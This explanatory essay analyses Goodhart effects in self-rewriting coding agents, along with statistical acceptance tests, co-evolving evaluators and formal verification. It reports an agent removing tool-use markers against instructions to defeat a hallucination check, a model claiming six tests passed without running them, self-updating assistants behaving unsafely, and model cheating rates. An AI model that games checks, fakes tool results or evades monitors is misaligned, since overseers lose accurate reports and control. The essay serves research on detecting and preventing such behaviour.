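*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly legendary example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents similar openings by letting them write the tests' expected outputs into their programs or edit the test files. A model that learned to exploit such openings in training would bring that habit into a self-rewriting search, even though its weights stay fixed there.

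### What self-rewriting adds

Manheim and Garrabrant mostly analyse a single choice among existing options. They mention evolution in a footnote, as a form of selection where each generation's options come from those selected in the last. Self-rewriting agents develop this way, which has consequences that a single choice doesn't have.

A child inherits nearly all its parent's code, including anything that raised the parent's score for the wrong reason. If a parent was selected because its prompt suited Django, its descendants start with the same prompt, and a test made of Django tasks does not select against it.

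The score also determines which agent writes the next change. Weak tests may favour a scaffold that stops as soon as the reported example works. When that scaffold later edits its own code, it may accept a new tool after trying it on one example. In a search where a fixed program proposes all the changes, selection can't make the proposals careless in this way.

The agent may even edit the code that records its own behavior. A DGM agent can't change the rules of the search, but its scaffold writes the logs that o1 uses to diagnose failures. If the scaffold stopped recording errors, o1 wouldn't see them.

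### Twenty generations of an invented search

Suppose a parent has ten children, and the search tests each child once and makes the highest scorer the next parent. A child's score differs from its parent's long-run average for three reasons: a real gain, which would also appear on other tasks; a benchmark-specific gain, which appears only on tasks like those in the selection set; and noise, which is luck in that one test. Each follows a bell curve centred on zero, so a change is as likely to hurt as to help, with a standard deviation of 2 points for real gains, 2 for benchmark-specific gains and 6 for noise. A test of about 23 tasks would be that noisy if the child had a 50% chance of passing a third of them and its results on the rest never varied.

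The children's scores then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 + 36), or 6.6 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 10.2 points above its parent's average. Each source contributes to that rise in proportion to its variance, so 0.9 points are real, another 0.9 are benchmark-specific, and 8.4 are noise.

The winner's children inherit its code, but the part of its score that came from luck does not carry over to them. The table shows the expected gains over the first agent, in points, if this continues over more generations.

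| Generation | Winner's score when selected | Same agent retested on the same tasks | Same agent on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 26.9 | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 45.5 | 37.1 | 18.6 |

Noise adds the same 8.4 points to every winner's score, and those points disappear on retesting. The benchmark-specific gains accumulate, from 0.9 points of the retested score in the first generation to 18.6 in the twentieth. The agent also keeps improving on other tasks, so in this version of the example a growing gap doesn't mean the search has stopped working.

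More careful testing wouldn't close the gap. If the search ran each child enough times to eliminate the noise, every generation would add 2.2 points of real gain and 2.2 points of benchmark-specific gain. Progress would be more than twice as fast, but half of it still wouldn't help on other tasks.

Real gains may also run out before benchmark-specific ones, since a scaffold has only so many obvious faults to fix. Suppose that after generation 10 no change brings any real gain, while benchmark-specific gains stay as easy to find. The winner's lead over its parent's average falls only from 10.2 points to 9.7. By generation 20 the score at selection has risen from 26.9 to 37.0 and the retested score from 18.6 to 28.3, but the gain on other tasks is still 9.3. Someone who followed only the scores would see progress slow somewhat, as it does in any maturing search.

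A small change to these assumptions makes selection harmful. Suppose every edit after generation 10 also makes the code slightly messier, which lowers performance on all tasks by half a point. The retested score still rises by about half a point per generation, but performance on other tasks falls by half a point per generation, and by generation 20 the agent has lost more than half its real gain.

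El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from pushing a score higher depends on how often the score and the goal differ by extreme amounts. In the weak form of the law, pushing the score further is useless, while in the strong form it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the differences have a long tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but not negligible.

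In the example, a benchmark-specific gain of 30 points would be 15 standard deviations above the mean and would practically never happen. But an agent that finds a way around a check can gain that much in one step. Suppose one child in 100 finds such a trick, worth 30 points on the benchmark and nothing elsewhere. That child would almost always win its generation, and all later agents would inherit the trick. Over 20 generations of ten children each, the chance that at least one child finds such a trick is 87%.

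### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues saw a jump of this kind in a side experiment with the DGM. They had noticed that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up its tool use, writing out a command and a result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six Django tests had passed, although it had called no tool.

They ran a 150-iteration search to fix this, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. Whenever the model really used a tool, the agent's code added special markers to the record. A separate function then searched the model's own text for those markers, since a marker there meant the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding invented tool use. An agent that avoided it completely could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, so the best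 possible average was 2.0.

One agent scored 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. The second change replaced the markers with a different kind of record, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checking function then found no markers, so it reported no invented tool use, but the underlying problem remained. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

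Another agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors first improved the record of tool calls, then tried fixes such as deleting the model's account of a call that never happened. Without intervention, the search would have returned the agent that disabled the check.

It isn't clear that the model was trying to cheat. The new record still held each tool's name, input and result in a tidier format, and a reviewer who saw only that edit might have taken it for routine maintenance. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this could be causal Goodhart without an adversary. Selection would reward the edit whether or not the model meant to cheat. But Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could read the checking functions during self-modification. They give no counts, but this suggests that some of the hacks were responses to the check rather than accidents.

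The case also doesn't show a gap that widened slowly, since the agent got around the check in two changes. That was unusually easy with three tasks and one narrow measure. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their main experiments, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations".

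Earlier self-improving programs had related problems. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated and tested its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed rules that had drifted in useless directions. The Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2024 system by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, used a language model to improve the scaffold that called it, and judged each version by the solutions it produced. Zhang and colleagues object that success on such tasks doesn't always match the abilities that self-improvement requires. The DGM was meant to avoid this by using coding tasks, but its side experiment scored agents on something else.

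### What studies have measured

No published experiment appears to show the gap between score and utility widening over generations. Several experiments show a related problem, that agents can become less safe as they improve at their tasks.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants rather than coding agents. The assistants work with a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an assistant first does five ordinary tasks and may update itself after feedback on how well it completed them. It then does five more tasks with updates switched off, each of which it could complete safely. It never receives feedback on safety, so task completion stands in for the score, and safety is a part of the utility that the score leaves out.

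Across three models, the assistants that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that had not. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the copies never did. That contrast exaggerates the effect, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the updated assistant failed and the other did not. Across all the task versions they tried, the updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the others 833 times (24%). Even these tasks came from a search for failures, so neither figure estimates how often such assistants fail in ordinary use.

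A useful change can do damage later. In one failure, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default. Updates to tools and reusable procedures led to unsafe behaviour in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for updates to the assistant's standing instructions and 37.1% for updates to its memory. A coding agent that rewrites its scaffold can change all of these. But each assistant could update itself during only five tasks, and the results don't show how the failure rate changed over those tasks.

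*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unforeseen or harmful results. It reports weakened safety training, reward hacking (also called objective hacking) during use, and insecure tools that agents created and then reused, even with leading models. Instructions to the agent reduced these problems only partly. Das and colleagues criticise the study for comparing evolved and unevolved agents only in aggregate, which does not show whether particular self-modifications caused the failures.

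Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 improve programs for six tasks, such as packing circles into a square, over 15 rounds. They saved the program after each round and later scored every saved version on held-out data. This is the right design for tracking real progress over time, but the agent was improving a program that solves a task, not its own scaffold. *SEAGym* (2026) allows a similar test of agents that do change their scaffolds. It keeps records of successive versions and sets some tasks aside for testing transfer.

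Researchers could make the missing measurement from the DGM's archive, without a new search. They could take ten agents from the winning line of descent and run each on 100 tasks that had never guided the search, which would cost about $5,800 at the DGM's prices. They would also need to rerun the agents on the selection set, so that they didn't mistake luck in the original scores for fitting. One run of each might not be enough. In the invented example, the gap grows by about 8 points between the first and tenth generations. With 60 selection tasks and 100 held-out tasks, if agents had a 50% chance of solving each task in a third of each set, noise alone would give that estimate a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

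### How much depends on the model

The DGM's objective hacking involved a model from 2024, and models now differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of models in 25 scenarios where an agent can pass a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

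Even a low rate of hacking matters in a search that keeps whatever scores well. Suppose each of 80 self-modifications gave the model one opportunity to hack, like those in Gray Swan's scenarios. The chance of at least one hack would be 47% at a rate of 0.8%, and 96% at a rate of 4.1%. The real danger is lower, because most changes to a scaffold offer no such opportunity. But one successful hack can be enough, because selection then favours the agent that contains it.

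Gray Swan attributes the habit to training that rewards a model for passing checks. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A better-behaved model would make deliberate hacks rarer but would not reduce unintended benchmark-specific gains.

### Archives and protected evaluators

The archive is the DGM's main protection against a bad line of descent. In the search on invented tool use, it kept the honest agent, which scored 1.67, alongside the hacked one, which scored 2.0, and the stored changes let Zhang and colleagues trace what had happened. They could have removed the hacked agent and its descendants and continued the search without starting again. But an archive helps only once someone has found the problem. Until then, the hacked agent's score counts in its favour, and the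 same benchmark-specific gains can accumulate in every branch.

Another reply is to keep the evaluator, the program or model that produces the score, where the agent can't change it. In the setup that *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* describes, the held-out data and the final scorer are outside the agent's workspace, scripts check for leaked answers and altered scoring, and the agent's original safety rules are restored before every round. In the DGM's side experiment, the checking function was out of the agent's reach, but it depended on markers that the agent's code had to write. Recording tool calls in the sandbox, outside that code, would have prevented this particular hack.

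This kind of protection works against tampering but doesn't correct an incomplete score. If the tests accept careless patches, even a perfectly protected evaluator will keep rewarding careless agents. ELITE avoids the pressure from task scores by leaving them out of the search, but it relies instead on a model's judgement of its own code.

Researchers can also look for hacks after they occur. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model was highly effective at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests added little. The DGM's edit to the markers was less clear, at least when read in isolation. Das and colleagues tried a monitor that reads the model's reasoning before it acts. On one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of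 those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. This is a serious weakness for agents that modify themselves mostly by writing new code.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* lets the evaluator change along with the agent. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that a species must keep adapting because its competitors do. The system builds on HGM's search, and each version contains an agent that does the work and an evaluator that judges that work. For coding, the evaluator is a code reviewer whose verdicts supplement the benchmark's tests.

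The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen reviewer judges every coding agent, so the standard stays the same. The search also develops rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen reviewer only if a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher than the frozen reviewer's. After a replacement, the program deletes all results that depended on the old reviewer, because mixing them with new ones would combine two standards.

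The anchor limits how much worse an evaluator can become. If Q is an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor and every estimate is within η of the true value, choosing the highest estimate guarantees that

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With estimates accurate to within 3 points, a replacement could be at most 6 points worse than its predecessor.

In some experiments, the system also collects work that the displaced evaluator had accepted and rewards later evaluators for rejecting it. A trick that worked on one evaluator should therefore stop working on later ones. This corrected a bias in reviewing scientific papers. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators had accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, while the new reviewer accepted both at similar rates. But the method also rewards evaluators for rejecting any good work in the collection. The new reviewer's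 overall accuracy was 80%, lower than that of the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

The coding results are encouraging but modest. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent from the search with an evolving reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The fixed search stopped finding better agents partway through its run, while the search with the evolving reviewer kept improving. The evolved agents' percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may have had as few as 28 tasks, which would make the lead only two tasks. On Polyglot, the two searches reached 71.7% and 69.9%, though the one with the evolving reviewer used fewer tokens. The evolving reviewer adds a second source of judgement and also changes during the search, so these comparisons don't show whether the extra judgement or the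 change helped.

Changing the tasks can work in a similar way. In another experiment, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. After the first epoch, the search added an obstacle that grew over time. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it.

Scores from different epochs are hard to compare when the evaluator changes between them. If an agent's approval rate falls from 60% to 50% after a new reviewer takes over, the agent may be as good as before, and a rise is just as hard to interpret. Coding agents still have the benchmark's tests as a fixed reference, but paper-writing agents have none. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* therefore names a best writer only within each epoch and compares writers afterwards using a fixed panel of four AI reviewers. The panel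 accepted 40.5% of papers by the best writer, compared with 21.8% for the search with fixed evaluators. Without the reviewer that the system itself had evolved, the figures are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the lead doesn't depend on that reviewer. But the individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers, and no human judged any of them. The results show that the writer became better at satisfying AI reviewers, but its papers may not be better.

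Agents and evaluators that evolve together may also start to miss the same errors. In the DeepSWE search, 83% of accepted code changes affected code that both the coding agent and the reviewer used. The researchers present this as an advantage, because one change can improve both. But a mistake in the shared code, such as a tool that skips certain files, could cause the agent to miss a bug and the reviewer to approve the patch.

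The anchor is meant to catch such errors, but it is also a fixed set of examples, and each replacement evaluator is selected for scoring high on it. Evaluators can therefore accumulate gains specific to the anchor, just as agents accumulate gains specific to the benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* keeps a separate test set that the search never sees. This set can show whether an evaluator has overfitted to the anchor's examples, but not whether there are errors in the human labels that both sets share.

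## Can a statistical test stand in for the proof?

A Gödel machine must prove that a change is worthwhile before making it, which nobody can do for most changes to a coding agent's scaffold. The DGM relies instead on scores that may be high by luck. Wu and colleagues proposed an approach between these two, the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. An SGM agent adopts a change only if the change passes a statistical test, and the tests get stricter over time to limit the chance that the agent ever adopts a change that doesn't help.

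### The acceptance rule

An SGM needs a fixed source of tasks and a fixed way to score each attempt from 0 to 1. The utility U of a version is its average score over that source. Any method may propose changes, using any logs and old results. Once the method has picked a candidate, the SGM freezes both the candidate and the current version. Both then attempt tasks freshly drawn from the source, and the test compares their results task by task. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate replaces the current version.

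How strong it must be depends on an error budget δ, for example 5%, which has to cover every test the agent will ever run. Before attempt k, the program reserves a share α_k of the budget. This is the highest probability with which the test may accept a candidate that is no better than the current version. One way to divide the budget is

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

which gives 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. A failed attempt uses up its share too, and restarting the program doesn't reset the count. Otherwise an agent could go on testing useless changes until one passed by luck.

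The proof that this works takes only a few lines. When attempt k begins, both versions are frozen, so it is already settled, though unknown, whether the candidate is better. If it isn't, the test accepts it with a probability of at most α_k, whatever happened earlier. The chance that attempt k ends in a false acceptance is therefore at most α_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

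P(any false acceptance, ever) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The attempts don't have to be independent, so each candidate can build on everything the agent has learned. The huge number of possible search histories ruined the error bars for a reused set of tasks, but it isn't a problem here because the candidate is frozen before the fresh tasks arrive.

With a 5% error budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the agent adopts raises U. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will adopt any changes, since an agent that rejects every change also satisfies the bound.

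Some of these tests let researchers check the results as they come in and stop early. One works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fifth of the money on the candidate at each task. The money grows by 20% if only the candidate solves the task, shrinks by 20% if only the current version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching $1/α is at most α. For the first attempt, the target is $40, which takes at least 21 wins.

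### How many tasks it takes

Suppose the candidate's true gain is μ, and the test may miss it with probability β. For a simple test that looks at the results once, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

tasks, where ln is the natural logarithm. To detect a 5-point gain 80% of the time on the first attempt, put μ = 0.05, α = 0.025 and β = 0.2. The formula gives about 8,140 tasks, each attempted by both versions.

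That is more than most searches would need. The formula assumes almost nothing about the scores, so it must cover even the case where the two versions get different results on every task. A standard paired test, such as McNemar's, needs only about 625 tasks if the two versions get different results on a fifth of them.

Even 625 tasks is more than SWE-bench Verified contains. At the DGM's price of $350 for 60 tasks, running both versions on 625 tasks would cost about $7,300, a third of the cost of the whole search. Running both on 8,140 tasks would cost about $95,000.

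With 60 tasks, only very large gains can pass the test. If the versions differ on 12 of the 60, the candidate has to win at least 10 of those 12, a lead of 13 points. Some studies use even fewer tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment with eight validation tasks. To pass at the 2.5% level, a new version would have to solve at least six tasks that the old one failed, and fail none that the old one solved.

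Neither of HGM's results is sufficient. Its 8.2-point gain on the 500 Verified tasks is large enough, but those tasks had guided the search, so they aren't fresh evidence. The 207 Lite tasks outside Verified were fresh, but HGM's agent led by only 11 tasks. If the two agents' results differed on a fifth of the 207, equally good agents would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time, so the result would fail the test.

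Testing every step of a search multiplies the cost. If someone plans 80 attempts and splits the 5% false-positive allowance equally among them, each test needs about 1,320 tasks to detect a 5-point gain, and all 80 would cost about $1.2 million at the DGM's prices. At the DeepSeek prices in the ELITE study, the same tests would cost about $12,000, which is still more than 250 times the cost of a DGM search in that study. The supply of tasks is then the harder problem, because the 80 tests would use more than 100,000 fresh tasks.

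There is also a good reason not to test every step of the DGM's search this way. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and an SGM would have rejected both. But an SGM can take its candidates from any search, so researchers could let the archive grow as before and test only the version they want to use. If the final agent really is 30 points better than the first, and their results differ on 40% of tasks, one test on about 40 fresh tasks would probably show the improvement, for less than $500. Researchers could therefore afford to test the total gain from a successful search, but not most of the small steps that produced it.

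### What happened in the experiments

None of Wu and colleagues' experiments used a coding agent. The experiment with the clearest results used Simpson's rule, which approximates the area under a curve by cutting it into slices. The versions differed only in the number of slices, from 8 to 64. A version's utility was the share of 36 areas it calculated to within an allowed error. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could check every acceptance.

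Each run began with 16 slices and made 40 proposals. A quick screen compared the two versions on eight randomly drawn problems. Some runs accepted any candidate that did better on the screen. Others followed the screen with a full test on up to 1,024 more problems, either at a constant 5% level or under SGM's shrinking budget. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs for each combination.

| Allowed error | Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility | Comparisons per run |
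|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Full test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Full test under SGM's budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Quick screen only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Full test at 5% each time | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Full test under SGM's budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

With the looser tolerance, the quick screen let through a harmful change in three quarters of the runs. SGM never did, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. The final utility still differed by less than two points, probably because later proposals could undo a bad change. With the stricter tolerance, the screen made no mistakes, so the full test only added comparisons. In both cases, the ordinary 5% test did as well as SGM with fewer comparisons, so the experiment supports careful testing but not the shared budget in particular.

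The budget made a difference in a simulation with much noisier comparisons, where 30% of the proposals had no effect. The ordinary 5% test made a false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and SGM in 0.15% to 0.20%. But nearly all the false acceptances that SGM avoided were of changes with no effect, which would not have lowered the agent's utility. SGM also missed more of the changes that would have helped. When the best proposals gained 0.10, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test, and its final utility was about a quarter as high.

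A further calculation shows how quickly the budget tightens. With at most 512 comparisons, a change worth 0.10 has a 28.7% chance of passing the ordinary 5% test. Under SGM's budget, its chance is 23.6% if it comes first, 4.6% if it comes tenth and 1.0% if it comes fortieth. These chances are low partly because the test always bets a fifth of the money. A win followed by a loss leaves 96 cents of every dollar, so a gain of 0.10 isn't quite enough to make the money grow in a typical run. But even the best possible test limited to 512 comparisons would accept such a change only 14.6% of the time on the tenth attempt.

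The last experiment ran a learning system through two full rounds. The system trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and then trained three copies further at different learning rates. The best copy was tested against the version it came from on 25,000 randomly drawn images. In the first round, only the new version was right on 3,941 images and only the old one on 954, so the new version replaced the old one. In the second, the candidate had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, and the program rejected it. On images not used in either decision, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 points.

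Both decisions look right, but two are too few to show how often the method errs over a long run. An ordinary 5% test would have made the same choices. Each test took about half a minute on one graphics card, whereas 25,000 paired coding tasks would cost about $290,000 at the DGM's prices.

Even people who design such tests can easily claim more than the evidence supports. The revised paper no longer describes several results as certified improvements, because the plotted bounds don't support them. One of these results was an average gain of 2.2 points over 30 pairs of training runs, but its lower bound was far below zero.

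### Why the acceptances run out

In the earlier example of 60 tasks, suppose the two versions always differ on exactly 12. A candidate's best possible result is to win all 12, which an equally good version would do by luck once in 4,096 tries, or 0.0244% of the time. On the thirteenth attempt, α is 0.0275%, so winning all 12 still passes. On the fourteenth, α is 0.0238%, and from then on no candidate can pass, however good it is.

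Wu and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose that no result of a single test is ever more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one with no gain. In the example, C is 2¹², or 4,096. A test that accepts a candidate with no gain at most α_k of the time then accepts any candidate at most C × α_k of the time. Adding this up over all attempts gives

expected number of acceptances ≤ C × δ

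This is finite, so the agent will eventually stop adopting changes, even if it runs forever and every proposal is an improvement.

The bound doesn't predict when that will happen. With 4,096 possible outcomes and a 5% budget, it allows about 205 acceptances, but for the tests with 512 comparisons the limit has 153 digits. The argument also depends on C staying the same, so an agent can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence at each attempt. The amount of evidence has to grow only fairly slowly. To detect a 5-point gain, the standard paired test needs about 625 tasks on the first attempt, 1,380 on the tenth and 2,130 on the eightieth.

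Shrinking gains are probably a bigger obstacle in practice. Most searches find their largest gains early, and halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it.

### An older version of the problem

Medical regulators faced this problem before it came up for coding agents. Software that reads scans or predicts a patient's risk can improve as more data comes in, but not if it is frozen after approval. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a framework for approving later modifications.

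Suppose a regulator accepts any update that is at most one point worse than the version it replaces. Ten such updates can leave the product ten points worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep". In their simulations, it happened regularly under policies with no guaranteed error rate. Two policies that limited bad approvals kept it under control and still approved nearly as many good updates. Feng and colleagues also noticed that approval gets harder to win as the error budget runs down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this work as a main forerunner of their own.

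The same creep could affect a coding agent that adopts any change with no measurable harm, since a small test set can't detect small harms. SGM rules this out by requiring every change to be an improvement, which is also why it rejects so many.

A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such tests control errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. That assumption fails for a hospital when its mix of patients changes, and for a coding agent when a company moves from Python to Rust, a change the error budget would not reflect. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends continuing to validate an agent after it goes into use.

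### The same idea applied to agents

Two frameworks from 2026 bring these tests closer to working agents. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds directly on SGM. Its design keeps the model frozen and adds several mechanisms for changing the model's instructions and scaffold, including an SGM-style test for scaffold edits.

On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left the SGM-style test out of these runs because it would have taken too long, so the gains came from other parts of the design, such as having the model write its own tests to reproduce each bug. Each result comes from a single run.

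Sengupta also notes that the published guarantees assume that tasks and evaluators don't depend on the agent. An agent that writes its own tests, or whose behaviour changes which tasks people give it, breaks that assumption. It is an open question whether the guarantees still hold for such an agent, since a theorem's conclusion can be true even when its conditions fail.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, by Qianshu Cai and colleagues, starts from a common worry about self-modification, that a change may fix some failures but break things that used to work. Its rule treats these two effects separately. Suppose the current agent fails half its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of four points on the half it solves. In the worst case, all of that change is loss, which lowers the overall score by two points. Gains on the tasks the agent used to fail must therefore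 raise the overall score by more than two points, plus a margin for measurement error.

If every accepted change passes this check, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole run, with a stated probability of error. But the rule also limits how far an agent can improve. An agent that already solves 97% of its tasks can gain at most three points, and the allowance for possible losses can cancel all of them. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that accepts some further improvements because it measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs any rule needs to confirm an improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

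Their experiment shows how many good changes such a rule can reject. A model wrote 288 modifications to a scaffold for data-science programming, and the rule, judging them on sets of 48 tasks, accepted two. On separate tasks, 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target of a five-point gain from failed tasks without too much change elsewhere. Some of those 95 were lucky, so the number of real improvements is lower. But the rule rejected at least one good change, whose gain three fresh runs had confirmed. On the original 48 tasks, that change's estimated gain from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the five-point target.

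### What the test can't replace

SGM compares two frozen versions on the next batch of tasks, whereas a Gödel machine would compare their whole futures. A change that makes later edits harder can therefore pass SGM's test.

In principle, researchers could define utility as the quality of an agent's eventual descendants and test that. Wu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between certifying one trained model and certifying the procedure that trained it. Certifying the procedure requires fresh runs of the whole procedure. For the DGM, each paired comparison would require two complete searches, at about $22,000 per search, and the test would need many pairs.

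The certificate also takes the utility as given. If the score rewards the wrong thing, extra tasks only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

The test also doesn't protect against contamination, since tasks that are new to the search can already be in the model's training data. A fresh sample can also repeat tasks from earlier tests. In the ImageNet-100 run, the program drew a new random sample of images for each test from one fixed pool, and some images came up in both rounds. This is mathematically sound, but it certifies improvement only on that pool. A coding agent tested on random draws from the same 500 tasks could slowly overfit to them and keep receiving valid certificates.

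Finally, an SGM must not be able to modify its evaluator, the fresh tasks or the record of the remaining budget, though it can improve everything else. *Gödel Machines* sets no such limit, since the machine it describes may rewrite even its own axioms if it can prove that doing so helps.

### Could proof come back?

Proofs became much easier to produce while statistical tests were replacing them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years.

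The proofs began from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any crash it, but can only try some of the possible inputs. Claude turned the tests into exact mathematical statements and proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and every input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, written for the proof checker Rocq, and a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, matches its published specification.

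Much of a coding agent's scaffold is ordinary code, and some useful facts about it could be proved in the same way. A proof could show that the DGM's editor for replacing one passage leaves the rest of the file unchanged, or that the loop that rejects empty patches always stops after three attempts. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* proposes guarantees that a new version never has more authority or a larger budget than its parent. Proofs about a Python scaffold would also need an exact description of Python and the libraries it uses, so they wouldn't follow directly from Anthropic's work on compiled programs.

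If every new version had needed a proof that each tool call writes a marker, the agent that removed the markers in the DGM's side experiment could not have passed. Such a proof also uses none of the error budget, so later changes are no harder to accept than earlier ones.

But someone has to think of the property before anyone can prove it. Metz makes this point about software verification in general in *Cyber Defence*, and adds that verified programs may still behave in ways their designers didn't anticipate. An Anthropic experiment suggests how much knowing the property matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a model that wrote informal proofs about code found all 21 known bugs when the researchers told it which rule the code should obey, but only eight when it had to work out the rule itself.

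In a few cases, a proof could even show that a change raises utility. Suppose a new version of the search tool returns exactly the same results in half the time. Because the model receives the same text as before, it should solve the same tasks, and a formula that rewards speed, like SICA's, would give a higher score.

Most of the changes that matter are meant to change how the model acts by altering what it reads. A proof about the scaffold's code can't establish that the model will then do better on future bugs, so for now the evidence has to come from running the agent on tasks.
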